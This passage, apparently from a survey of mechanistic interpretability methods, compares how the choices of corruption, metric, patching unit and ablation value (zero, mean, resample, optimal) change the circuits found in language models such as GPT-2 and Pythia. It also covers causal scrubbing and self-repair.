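Researchers seldom state these assumptions explicitly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give a similar list for patching, with the added condition that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. This condition matters for claiming that a circuit is complete, but isn't needed for a claim about one head. Of ten interpretability papers they examined, none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report no such section in a larger sample of 30, but the coders for that sample read only abstracts and basic details, so this result adds little.

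Even when the assumptions hold, the result has limited scope. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that patching supports claims about how an edit changes a metric over the prompts tested. It does not show that the component is the only mechanism for the behaviour, or that the effect will hold on other prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the reported score as an average over a population of intervention tests. Readers therefore need to know how the researcher chose the prompt pairs, and also the components if the score averages over them.

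### Noise or a different prompt

The main alternative to Meng and colleagues' random noise is to swap the subject for another of the same kind, which Zhang and Nanda call symmetric token replacement. They compared both methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. They then restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time.

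The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, which fits the claim by Meng and colleagues that early and middle MLP layers recall facts. The peak was much less distinct with token replacement. Across the window sizes tested, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

Noise does not always exaggerate the peak, so readers cannot simply discount older results. When Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave sharper peaks for addition and subtraction, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

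The choice of corruption also affects which heads a search finds. In one task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the 45, either with noise or by replacing it with 01, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With logit difference as the metric, they detected five heads using token replacement. Earlier studies had found four of these by more elaborate methods. Using noise, they detected three of those five heads and five others.

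Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model outside the conditions it was trained for. No text produces a noisy embedding, so the third assumption may fail before the researcher has patched anything. On the IOI task, noise made duplicate token head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although other evidence shows that it helps. Noise also changed the name movers' attention patterns in ways that token replacement did not. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

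Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable swap exists, and later work has largely followed. Heimersheim and Nanda noted in 2024 that recent work rarely used noise. They also noted that its success depends heavily on the amount, since the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Adding noise also doesn't provide a wrong answer for the logit difference, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the paired prompt for their comparison.

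But a prompt made of real words can still be unnatural. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment whose clean prompt lists opposites ("Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?") and whose corrupted prompt breaks the relation ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?"). Few texts contain lists of unrelated pairs like those in the corrupted prompt. Researchers should check what the model does with such prompts before patching.

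### Which words to change

An IOI sentence contains three names, and a researcher can corrupt any of them. Zhang and Nanda tried two versions on GPT-2 small, each over 500 sentences. In the first, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", as in the three-run procedure described earlier. In the second, they replaced both names in the opening clause with unrelated ones and left the later "John" alone. With token replacement and logit difference, the detected heads were:

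| Head type | Second "John" changed | Both names in the first clause changed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5 | None |
| S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None |
| Name mover | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Someone who used only the first corruption would miss two of the three name movers (the heads that write the answer), and someone who used only the second would conclude that the S-inhibition heads play no part.

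The sentences suggest why. The second corruption removes "Mary" from the prompt, so restoring an S-inhibition head can change where the name movers attend but can't give them a "Mary" to copy. Only a head whose stored output carries the name can bring it back. The first corruption leaves both names in the prompt, so redirecting the name movers is enough to restore the answer. An S-inhibition head that redirects several of them at once can have a larger effect than any one name mover. Large effects also increase the standard deviation, which makes it harder for smaller ones to pass the threshold.

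Heimersheim and Nanda set out what different corruptions can reveal. Adapted to the sentence about John and Mary, their main cases are:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What differs from the clean sentence | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object is now "John", in first place | The indirect object's identity and position together |
| Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object is now "John", still in second place | Its identity alone |
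| Alice and Bob … Alice | New names, same structure | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | New names and no repetition | All of the above |

They advise starting with narrow changes, which help show what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, they would change everything the circuit supposedly handles, patch corrupted activations into every component outside it, and check that the model still answers correctly.

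Recent studies of other tasks use the same freedom. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, the clean prompt is "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption changes "apple" to "ada", another changes the letter from "a" to "p", and a third changes both. The first two both change the right answer from 1 to 2, so the logit difference compares the same two numbers. But patching can trace only the word in the first experiment and only the letter in the second. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates the label of a multiple-choice answer from its content by swapping one or the other, and remarks that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

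### How much to replace at once

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest working from coarse to fine. A first sweep replaces the whole residual stream at each layer and position, and later sweeps replace the outputs of individual MLPs and heads. The next step is path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another. Suppose head A affects the output, and head B reads from A. A might work through B, or it might write to the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the result. Patching each head in turn gives the same results in both cases, but cutting the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them.

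The unit also determines what a peak in the results means. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 also restores what every earlier layer added at that position. Restoring the output of the layer-15 MLP restores only what that MLP added, which is usually a much smaller change. To get a stronger signal, Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers together and moved this window through the model.

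If each layer contributed independently, restoring a window of layers would have the same effect as restoring each layer separately and adding up the results. Zhang and Nanda tested this on factual recall. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in Meng and colleagues' work, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects. Other combinations of metric and corruption typically gave a gap of at least 20%. When they patched single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak.

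They offer two possible reasons. Restoring several layers may stop corrupted information from passing between them, which patching one layer cannot do. Or the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. In either case, the result applies to the whole window, so a peak centred on layer 15 does not show that layer 15 recalls the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

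Researchers still patch wide windows of layers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes patching blocks of eight layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Each result therefore covers a quarter of the layers. That may be fine for predicting whether an intervention will change the answer, but it is too coarse for finding a circuit.

Joint patching can also reveal things that no series of single patches will show clearly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which the output of a component A feeds a later component B. Patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A at its original value. Neither patch produces a state in which A has changed but B differs from what it would compute from the new A. Two explanations that disagree only about such states will therefore fit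 all the single-patch results equally well.

Real models are less tidy, so single patches give only a little evidence about these states. Kadu and colleagues compared the two designs in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, each with a pair of attention outputs. In 171 runs, the interaction they expected from the connection between A and B was over ten times more visible with joint patching, measured by its mean square. An interaction that is hard to see may also be small. In the median run on an S-inhibition head and a name mover in the IOI circuit, changing the first altered the effect of the second by only 2.6% of that effect's typical size.

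### Which run to patch into

Denoising and noising use the same pair of prompts but test different claims. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the prompt is corrupted, while noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary when the rest of the run is normal. In mediation terms, both measure an indirect effect, but denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and noising from the clean one.

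Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words.

Suppose the researcher denoises one component at a time. Restoring the head does not recover "Prize", because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the embedding of "Peace" also fails, because "Nobel" is missing. Restoring the neuron works, because its stored value already reflects both words, so denoising identifies only the neuron. Noising identifies every part of the circuit, because corrupting either embedding, the head or the neuron is enough to lose "Prize".

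A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't show that the component performs the task alone. Its clean activation depends on the earlier components that helped produce it, so the patch includes their contributions too. A head can also contribute to the task without being "necessary", since noising it may have little effect if other heads can take over its role. Both "sufficient" and "necessary" apply only to the difference between the two prompts.

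Zhang and Nanda ran all their comparisons by denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their warnings about corruption and metrics probably apply to noising too, but the effects may differ in size.

### What to measure

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the correct answer can hide heads that suppress that answer. On clean IOI sentences, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 0.48. After Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. A probability can't be negative, so no patch to this run could lower it by more than 0.03, however strongly the head suppressed "Mary".

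Their threshold made this worse. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head counted only if its effect was −0.027 or lower, which meant removing nine tenths of the remaining probability. Negative name mover 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it using probability, though they detected it using logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither negative name mover using probability.

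This happens because a head's effect on probability depends on the starting probability. If a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, a probability of 0.48 falls by about 0.23, but a probability of 0.03 falls by only about 0.019. The same change in the logit therefore makes the head look about twelve times as important in the first run as in the second.

The metric can also change which tokens in a prompt seem to matter most. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP patches at the last subject token and divided by the total for the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, and a ratio below 1 means the middle tokens had the larger total. Probability therefore gives much stronger support than logit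 difference to the claim that the model recalls facts mainly at the last subject token.

Dividing by a small probability causes a different distortion. In earlier work on arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a metric that includes the rise in the right answer's probability divided by its value in the corrupted run. This ratio is 20 for a rise from 0.001 to 0.021, but 0.2 for an equal rise from 0.10 to 0.12. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak that the metric gives with token replacement, and traced it largely to the tiny denominator.

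Ratios are not always a problem. Vig and colleagues divided the probability of "he" by that of "she", and the logarithm of this ratio is exactly the logit difference, because the softmax denominators cancel. In their example, the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, so the logit difference rises by about 4.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the common metrics in more detail. The table summarises their advice on these metrics, including KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

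| Metric | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Comparing two specific answers, including partial and harmful effects | Can rise because a patch damages the wrong answer |
| Log probability | Relative changes in the right answer's probability | Levels off near certainty, and also rises for a component that favours every name |
| Probability | Seeing how likely the answer actually is | Depends heavily on the starting point |
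| Accuracy or rank | Checking a finished circuit | Misses contributions that don't change the ranking |
| KL divergence | Comparing the whole output with the clean run | Also counts changes unrelated to the task |

They recommend computing several of these metrics, since doing so takes little computation compared with running the model. If the metrics disagree, the reason is often informative. For example, a head that raises the score of every name equally will raise the log probability of "Mary" but leave the logit difference unchanged.

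Some papers still use probability as their metric. *Causality ≠ Invariance*, for example, scores each head by how much it raises the probability of the expected word in a corrupted prompt. This is defensible when searching for heads that promote the right answer, because a strong effect will usually be visible. But it is poor evidence that a model has no heads that suppress the right answer, unless the corrupted probability is high enough for such heads to lower it noticeably.

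## Choosing what to put in place of an activation

Swapping an activation between two matched prompts reveals only what differs between those prompts. To find out what a component contributes more generally, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its usual output with something else. The replacement might be zero, an average, the component's activation on some other prompt, or a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible. These choices remove different information, so two researchers who ablate the same head can disagree about whether it matters.

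### Four replacement values

Write $z(x)$ for a component's activation on prompt $x$, and $D$ for a reference dataset of prompts. The four replacements are:

| Ablation | Replacement for $z(x)$ | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mu = E_{x' \sim D}[z(x')]$ | Everything that varies across $D$ | The average activation |
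| Resample | $z(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | The link between the activation and the current prompt | Whatever all prompts in $D$ share, and the usual spread of values |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a E_x[L(x, a)]$ | Everything that varies between prompts | A constant that suits the rest of the model |

In the last row, $L(x, a)$ is the model's loss, a measure of its error, on prompt $x$ when the component outputs $a$.

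*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) splits an activation into an average and a deviation from it, $z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resampling keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta(x)$ with another prompt's deviation. For example, a head in the IOI task might raise the score of every name by 2 and the score of the right name by a further 1. Its average output over sentences with many different names still raises the score of every name, but hardly raises "Mary" above the others. When "Mary" is the right name, mean ablation therefore removes her extra score, while zero ablation also removes the increase shared by all names.

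For this reason, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, supplies only token positions. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling this connection changes nothing, while zeroing it removes information the head needs.

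An earlier paper counted the connection as part of the true circuit and found that three automated search methods, all of which used or approximated resampling, failed to recover that circuit fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to test individual connections and compared all three with the circuit that resampling requires. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

Zero ablation also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. A head might always write 10 in some direction, plus a small variation, and a later layer might subtract the 10 again. If training had instead produced 50 in both places, the network would compute the same function, but zeroing the head would shift the later layer's input by 50 instead of 10. Mean ablation and resampling would give the same results in both networks.

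Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024. It replaces a component's activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss, to measure how well the rest of the model could do if the component carried no information about the prompt. Its loss is never higher than under zero or mean ablation, because 0 and $\mu$ are among the possible constants. Its loss is also no higher than the average loss under resampling, because each resampled activation is a constant applied without regard to the current prompt, and the average loss over constants cannot be lower than the minimum. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest estimate of a component's importance among the four methods, provided the researcher measures importance by the same loss and on the same prompts. It requires a separate optimisation for every component or set of components, and the resulting constant may be one that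 the component never outputs on real text.

### The average activation and the average effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resampling, which averages the effects of many insertions.

Let $f(z)$ be the metric on one prompt when the component outputs $z$ and everything later in the network recomputes. Mean ablation measures $f(E[z])$ and resampling estimates $E[f(z)]$. To compare them, expand $f$ around the average activation $\mu$:

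$$f(z) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu) \cdot (z - \mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(z - \mu)^\top H (z - \mu),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $\mu$, which describes its curvature. Now average over the reference dataset. The middle term disappears, because $z - \mu$ averages to zero. The last term depends on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the activation's entries vary and vary together:

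$$E[f(z)] - f(E[z]) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H \Sigma).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single number $z$, the gap is half the second derivative times the variance. If $f$ is linear, $H$ is zero and the two methods agree exactly. Otherwise they differ more when the metric curves more or the activation varies more. The formula is exact for quadratic functions and approximate for others, and the approximation tends to be less accurate when the activations spread far from $\mu$.

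Mean ablation can give a nonzero effect for information that the network doesn't use. Suppose $z$ is $+1$ on half the prompts and $-1$ on the other half, and the rest of the network computes $f(z) = z^2$. The output is always 1, so the sign of $z$ is irrelevant. Resampling replaces $z$ with $+1$ or $-1$, so the output stays at 1 and the measured effect is correctly zero. Mean ablation replaces $z$ with 0, an activation that never occurs, so the output falls to 0 and the measured effect is 1. The formula gives the same gap, since the second derivative is 2, the variance is 1, and half their product is 1.

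The softmax gives attention this kind of curvature. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, and an earlier component sets the score of "Mary" relative to "John" to 0 on half the reference prompts and to 6 on the rest. The weight on "Mary" is then 0.5 or 0.998, which averages 0.75. Mean ablation of the earlier component would set the score to its average of 3, which gives a weight of 0.95, so the head would attend to "Mary" much more strongly than it does on average.

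The gap between mean ablation and resampling will usually be small for a late head that writes directly to the output if the metric is logit difference, because logit difference is linear in the head's output apart from the final rescaling. The gap can be larger for earlier heads, which act through later softmaxes and MLPs. Using probability or loss as the metric adds another nonlinearity.

Resampling also distorts the result, because it inserts wrong information, while mean ablation only removes information. Suppose a model has to predict a target that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the component's activation $z$ is the model's prediction, which is always right. Mean ablation predicts 0 every time, for a squared error of 1. Resampling predicts correctly half the time and otherwise misses by 2, for an average squared error of 2. In general, the error in this setting is $\mathrm{Var}(z)$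 for mean ablation and $2\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$ for resampling. Both methods show that the component matters, but the effect is twice as large under resampling because it gives the model a wrong answer half the time. The smaller number is the better measure of how much error comes from losing the information, and optimal ablation would also give that number here.

### What to average or sample over

The reference dataset determines which information stays constant. McGrath and colleagues regard this as an advantage of resampling, because researchers can choose prompts that control for confounding properties of the input. To test their IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Those averages keep the grammar and the fact that a name comes next. An average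 over the model's whole training data would keep very little of either, so a circuit that passes the first test could fail the second even if it correctly describes how the model handles names.

A dataset can also be too narrow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model reads Python code and predicts whether a variable should be followed by ".add" or "+=", depending on whether it holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model needs that part to find where the variable was defined. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that paired patching made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits. They instead replaced activations with their averages over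 the training data.

Researchers must also decide whether to compute a separate average for each position in the prompt or a single average over all positions. Suppose that, in a 20-token prompt, a component outputs 100 at the first token, which is an attention sink, and 0 at the other 19. The single average is 5, which is wrong at every position, while separate averages keep 100 at the first token and 0 elsewhere. But averaging by position requires prompts that line up. If the fourth token is a name in one template and a verb in another, the average mixes the two and fits neither. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging within templates. When prompts vary freely in length and structure, their positions don't line up, and even a resampled activation may come from a token with a different role.

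The size of the dataset matters for a less obvious reason. An average over $n$ prompts still contains some chance variation, with covariance $\Sigma/n$. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives a remaining gap of about

$$E[f(\bar{z}_n)] - f(\mu) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $\bar{z}_n$ is the average of the $n$ activations. With $n = 1$ this is just resampling, and as $n$ grows it becomes true mean ablation. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template, so by this estimate their averages retained about a seventh of the gap. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as they enlarged the dataset, and that resampling gave lower scores than averaging over 100 prompts. Both results are what the formula predicts if the curvature is mostly negative.

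A researcher who resamples several components at once can take all their activations from the same alternative prompt (joint resampling) or each from a different one (independent resampling). Suppose two components always agree, both outputting $+1$ or both $-1$, and the rest of the network multiplies them, so the output is always 1. Joint resampling keeps the two in agreement, so the output doesn't change. Independent resampling sets the covariance between them to zero, so they disagree half the time and the output averages 0. Joint resampling is suitable for testing whether the pair passes on anything about the current prompt. Testing whether the model relies on their agreement requires independent resampling, although the mismatched pairs may never occur together in normal use.

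### The case for each replacement

McGrath and colleagues favour resampling because every replacement is an activation that the component has produced, so it has the usual size and structure, including the few extremely large entries common in language models. Zero is usually an abnormal value unless the model's training included randomly switching off layers. Even so, a resampled activation from one prompt can form an unnatural combination with the rest of a run on another.

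Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model with activations from 15 alternative prompts. On average, this removed the ablated layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer, but the effect varied substantially between replacements. With 15 independent draws, the standard error of the average is about a quarter of the standard deviation of single draws, and halving that error would take 60 draws.

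Lawrence Chan and colleagues built a stricter test on resampling in 2022, which they called causal scrubbing. It checks a complete explanation of a behaviour, one that specifies what each relevant component responds to and which components are irrelevant. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, the test has two conditions:

1. If the explanation treats two activations of a component as equivalent, exchanging them should not harm performance.
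2. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any other that it produces on the reference data should not harm performance either.

One explanation of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit is that they pass on only the position of the repeated name. Under the first condition, their outputs should then be interchangeable between sentences that have different names in the same positions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, exchanging them reduced the model's logit difference by almost a third, so the explanation would fail, although it captures most of the effect. The full procedure also separates every path from the input to the output, so a component can receive different replacements along different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the test impractical.

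Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation but concede that it is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every unit outside it was held at its average activation. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully satisfy causal scrubbing, and that in early results its second condition alone was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

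Chan and colleagues objected that mean ablation can put a model in an unprincipled, abnormal state, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model relies on. Gao and colleagues reply that the abnormal state matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant units. Even then, they argue, it should hurt performance much more often than help, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. To reduce the risk from lost variation, they also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance.

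This defence works best for the claim they were testing, that a circuit is sufficient. If mean ablation of the other units causes false damage, the researcher will keep more units than necessary, which is fairly harmless. But when a researcher ablates a single head and uses the drop in performance to measure its importance, false damage exaggerates that importance. Mean ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. If a component outside the circuit adds random errors to the answer, fixing that component at its average removes the errors, and the circuit can then outperform the whole model. Resampling would leave errors of the usual size.

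Park, Jeong and Kang make a practical case for zero ablation. They compared groups of attention heads in models trained to reason at length about mathematics, to see what happens when a group is switched off completely. Their prompts varied so much in length, meaning and stage of reasoning that a suitable reference dataset for mean ablation was hard to construct. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, performance on a set of competition problems fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they mean-ablated five heads associated with reasoning or five associated with the original model. They chose zero ablation instead, and say that a large drop shows only that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

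Their results illustrate why that qualification matters. In the same model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to 0. The model is unlikely to solve mathematics by recalling trivia, so the intervention more likely broke something the model needs for any task. In a larger model, zeroing the corresponding heads did no such damage, and on one benchmark the score rose from 40 to 50. Groups of heads may differ only in how badly their removal disrupts later layers, so the clearer separation between groups under zero ablation is not a reason to prefer it.

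Random controls can help with this problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared zeroing a circuit with zeroing a random set of components outside it, matched in number and type. Across six tasks and five models, circuits made of heads and MLPs were important for most tasks by this standard, but not specific to them. For circuits found with one of two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions, so the choice of replacement does not always matter.

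### How much the choice changes the result

The best-studied example of sensitivity is the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues held everything outside it at average values and reported that the model kept 87% of its logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the details of that test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
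| Ablate at every position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts for the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Higher |

Of these variants, ablating individual connections at the specified positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, yet it gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the ablated model preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. When Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads, resampling reliably lowered the score, but when they ablated individual connections, the difference was not statistically significant.

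The last row of the table concerns whether to average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the full model barely prefers either name, the percentage can become enormous, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even without these extreme cases, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

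In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the choice of replacement affects a conclusion about specialisation. The task is to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the answer is "D". Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automated search based on resampling to look for circuits in five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of them. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, which might suggest that the models copy these words in different ways.

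To test this, they began with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. If the added connections were specialised, they should raise accuracy most on words from the band where the search found them. The table gives the gain in accuracy on that band, then on the others.

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
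| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

With resampling, the connections helped slightly more on their own band in all five models, and the difference was statistically significant in each. With mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it reversed slightly in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produced the small advantage.

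The numbers don't quite support that conclusion. In the three largest models, the advantage under mean ablation is two to four times as large as under resampling, so the lack of statistical significance does not show that it disappeared. The reversals under zero ablation are about 0.001 or less, and they occur in models that could barely do the task after zeroing, so no real difference could have shown up there. Whether there is a slight specialisation therefore remains open. The broader finding is firmer, because most of the gain carried over to other bands under both resampling (at least 81%) and mean ablation (at least 66%).

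Averages can also distort denoising. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Pythia-1B eight labelled examples followed by a description of a dog. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the model answered "cat". Patching in the attention outputs of three layers from a prompt with the same description but balanced labels recovered 98.4% of the gap in the probability of "dog". Replacing these matched activations with an average over other balanced prompts recovered 108.1%, more than the balanced prompts themselves achieved. Liu attributes the difference to a small upward bias from averaging. The average may cancel quirks of individual prompts that normally weaken the answer. A recovery above 100% is a warning sign, but the same bias would go unnoticed if it raised a result from 80% to 90%.

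### Choosing and reporting a replacement

The replacement should delete the information that the claim is about and keep everything else as normal as possible. In practice, this suggests the following choices:

- For a claim that a component passes on a particular fact about the prompt, resample from prompts that differ in that fact and match in other respects. Use enough draws that the standard error is small compared with the effect.
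- For a claim that a circuit is sufficient, resample everything outside it if the circuit can pass so strict a test. If it can't, use mean ablation and describe the result as weaker evidence.
- To estimate how much worse the model would do without a component's information, use optimal ablation, or mean ablation if the optimisation is too expensive.
- For a claim about switching a component off completely, or when there is no suitable reference dataset, use zero ablation and compare it with random sets of the same size and type.

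Reporting both mean ablation and resampling on the same reference dataset is useful whatever the main choice, since the second result takes little extra work. If they agree, curvature probably doesn't explain the result. If mean ablation has a large effect and resampling has almost none, the average may be an abnormal value, as in the example with $z = \pm 1$. The researcher can check this by plotting the metric as the activation moves gradually from its usual value to the average. If resampling does much more damage than mean ablation, the model may be reacting to false information without depending much on the true information.

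Miller and colleagues recommend describing the procedure precisely. For an ablation, this means stating the reference dataset and its size, whether averages are specific to each position, and whether several components share the same resampled prompt. If the result is a percentage, readers also need to know whether the researcher averaged before or after dividing, and how much the score varies between prompts.

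## Backup components and effects that depend on each other

A small patching effect can mean that a component does nothing or that other components make up for its loss. Backup heads do this when researchers disable the three name mover heads.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They compared two measures of each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute.

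They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also takes input away from later layers. In most layers it was smaller. In the middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers that contributed more than before, and some from MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit and now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

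Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that token's logit and resampling removes this contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

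Many late heads showed self-repair on average, in models of several sizes and families. But the amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. So a researcher can't correct a patching result by assuming that a fixed share of every effect, say 70%, is missing.

Some self-repair happens without any component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division shrinks the remaining logits less. If the new factor is $S'$ and no later component responds, the change is

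$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

With a logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation alone has offset more than half of the lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as rough. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

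In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured each source of repair separately on the IOI task. When they zeroed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer suppressing it less, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalisation.

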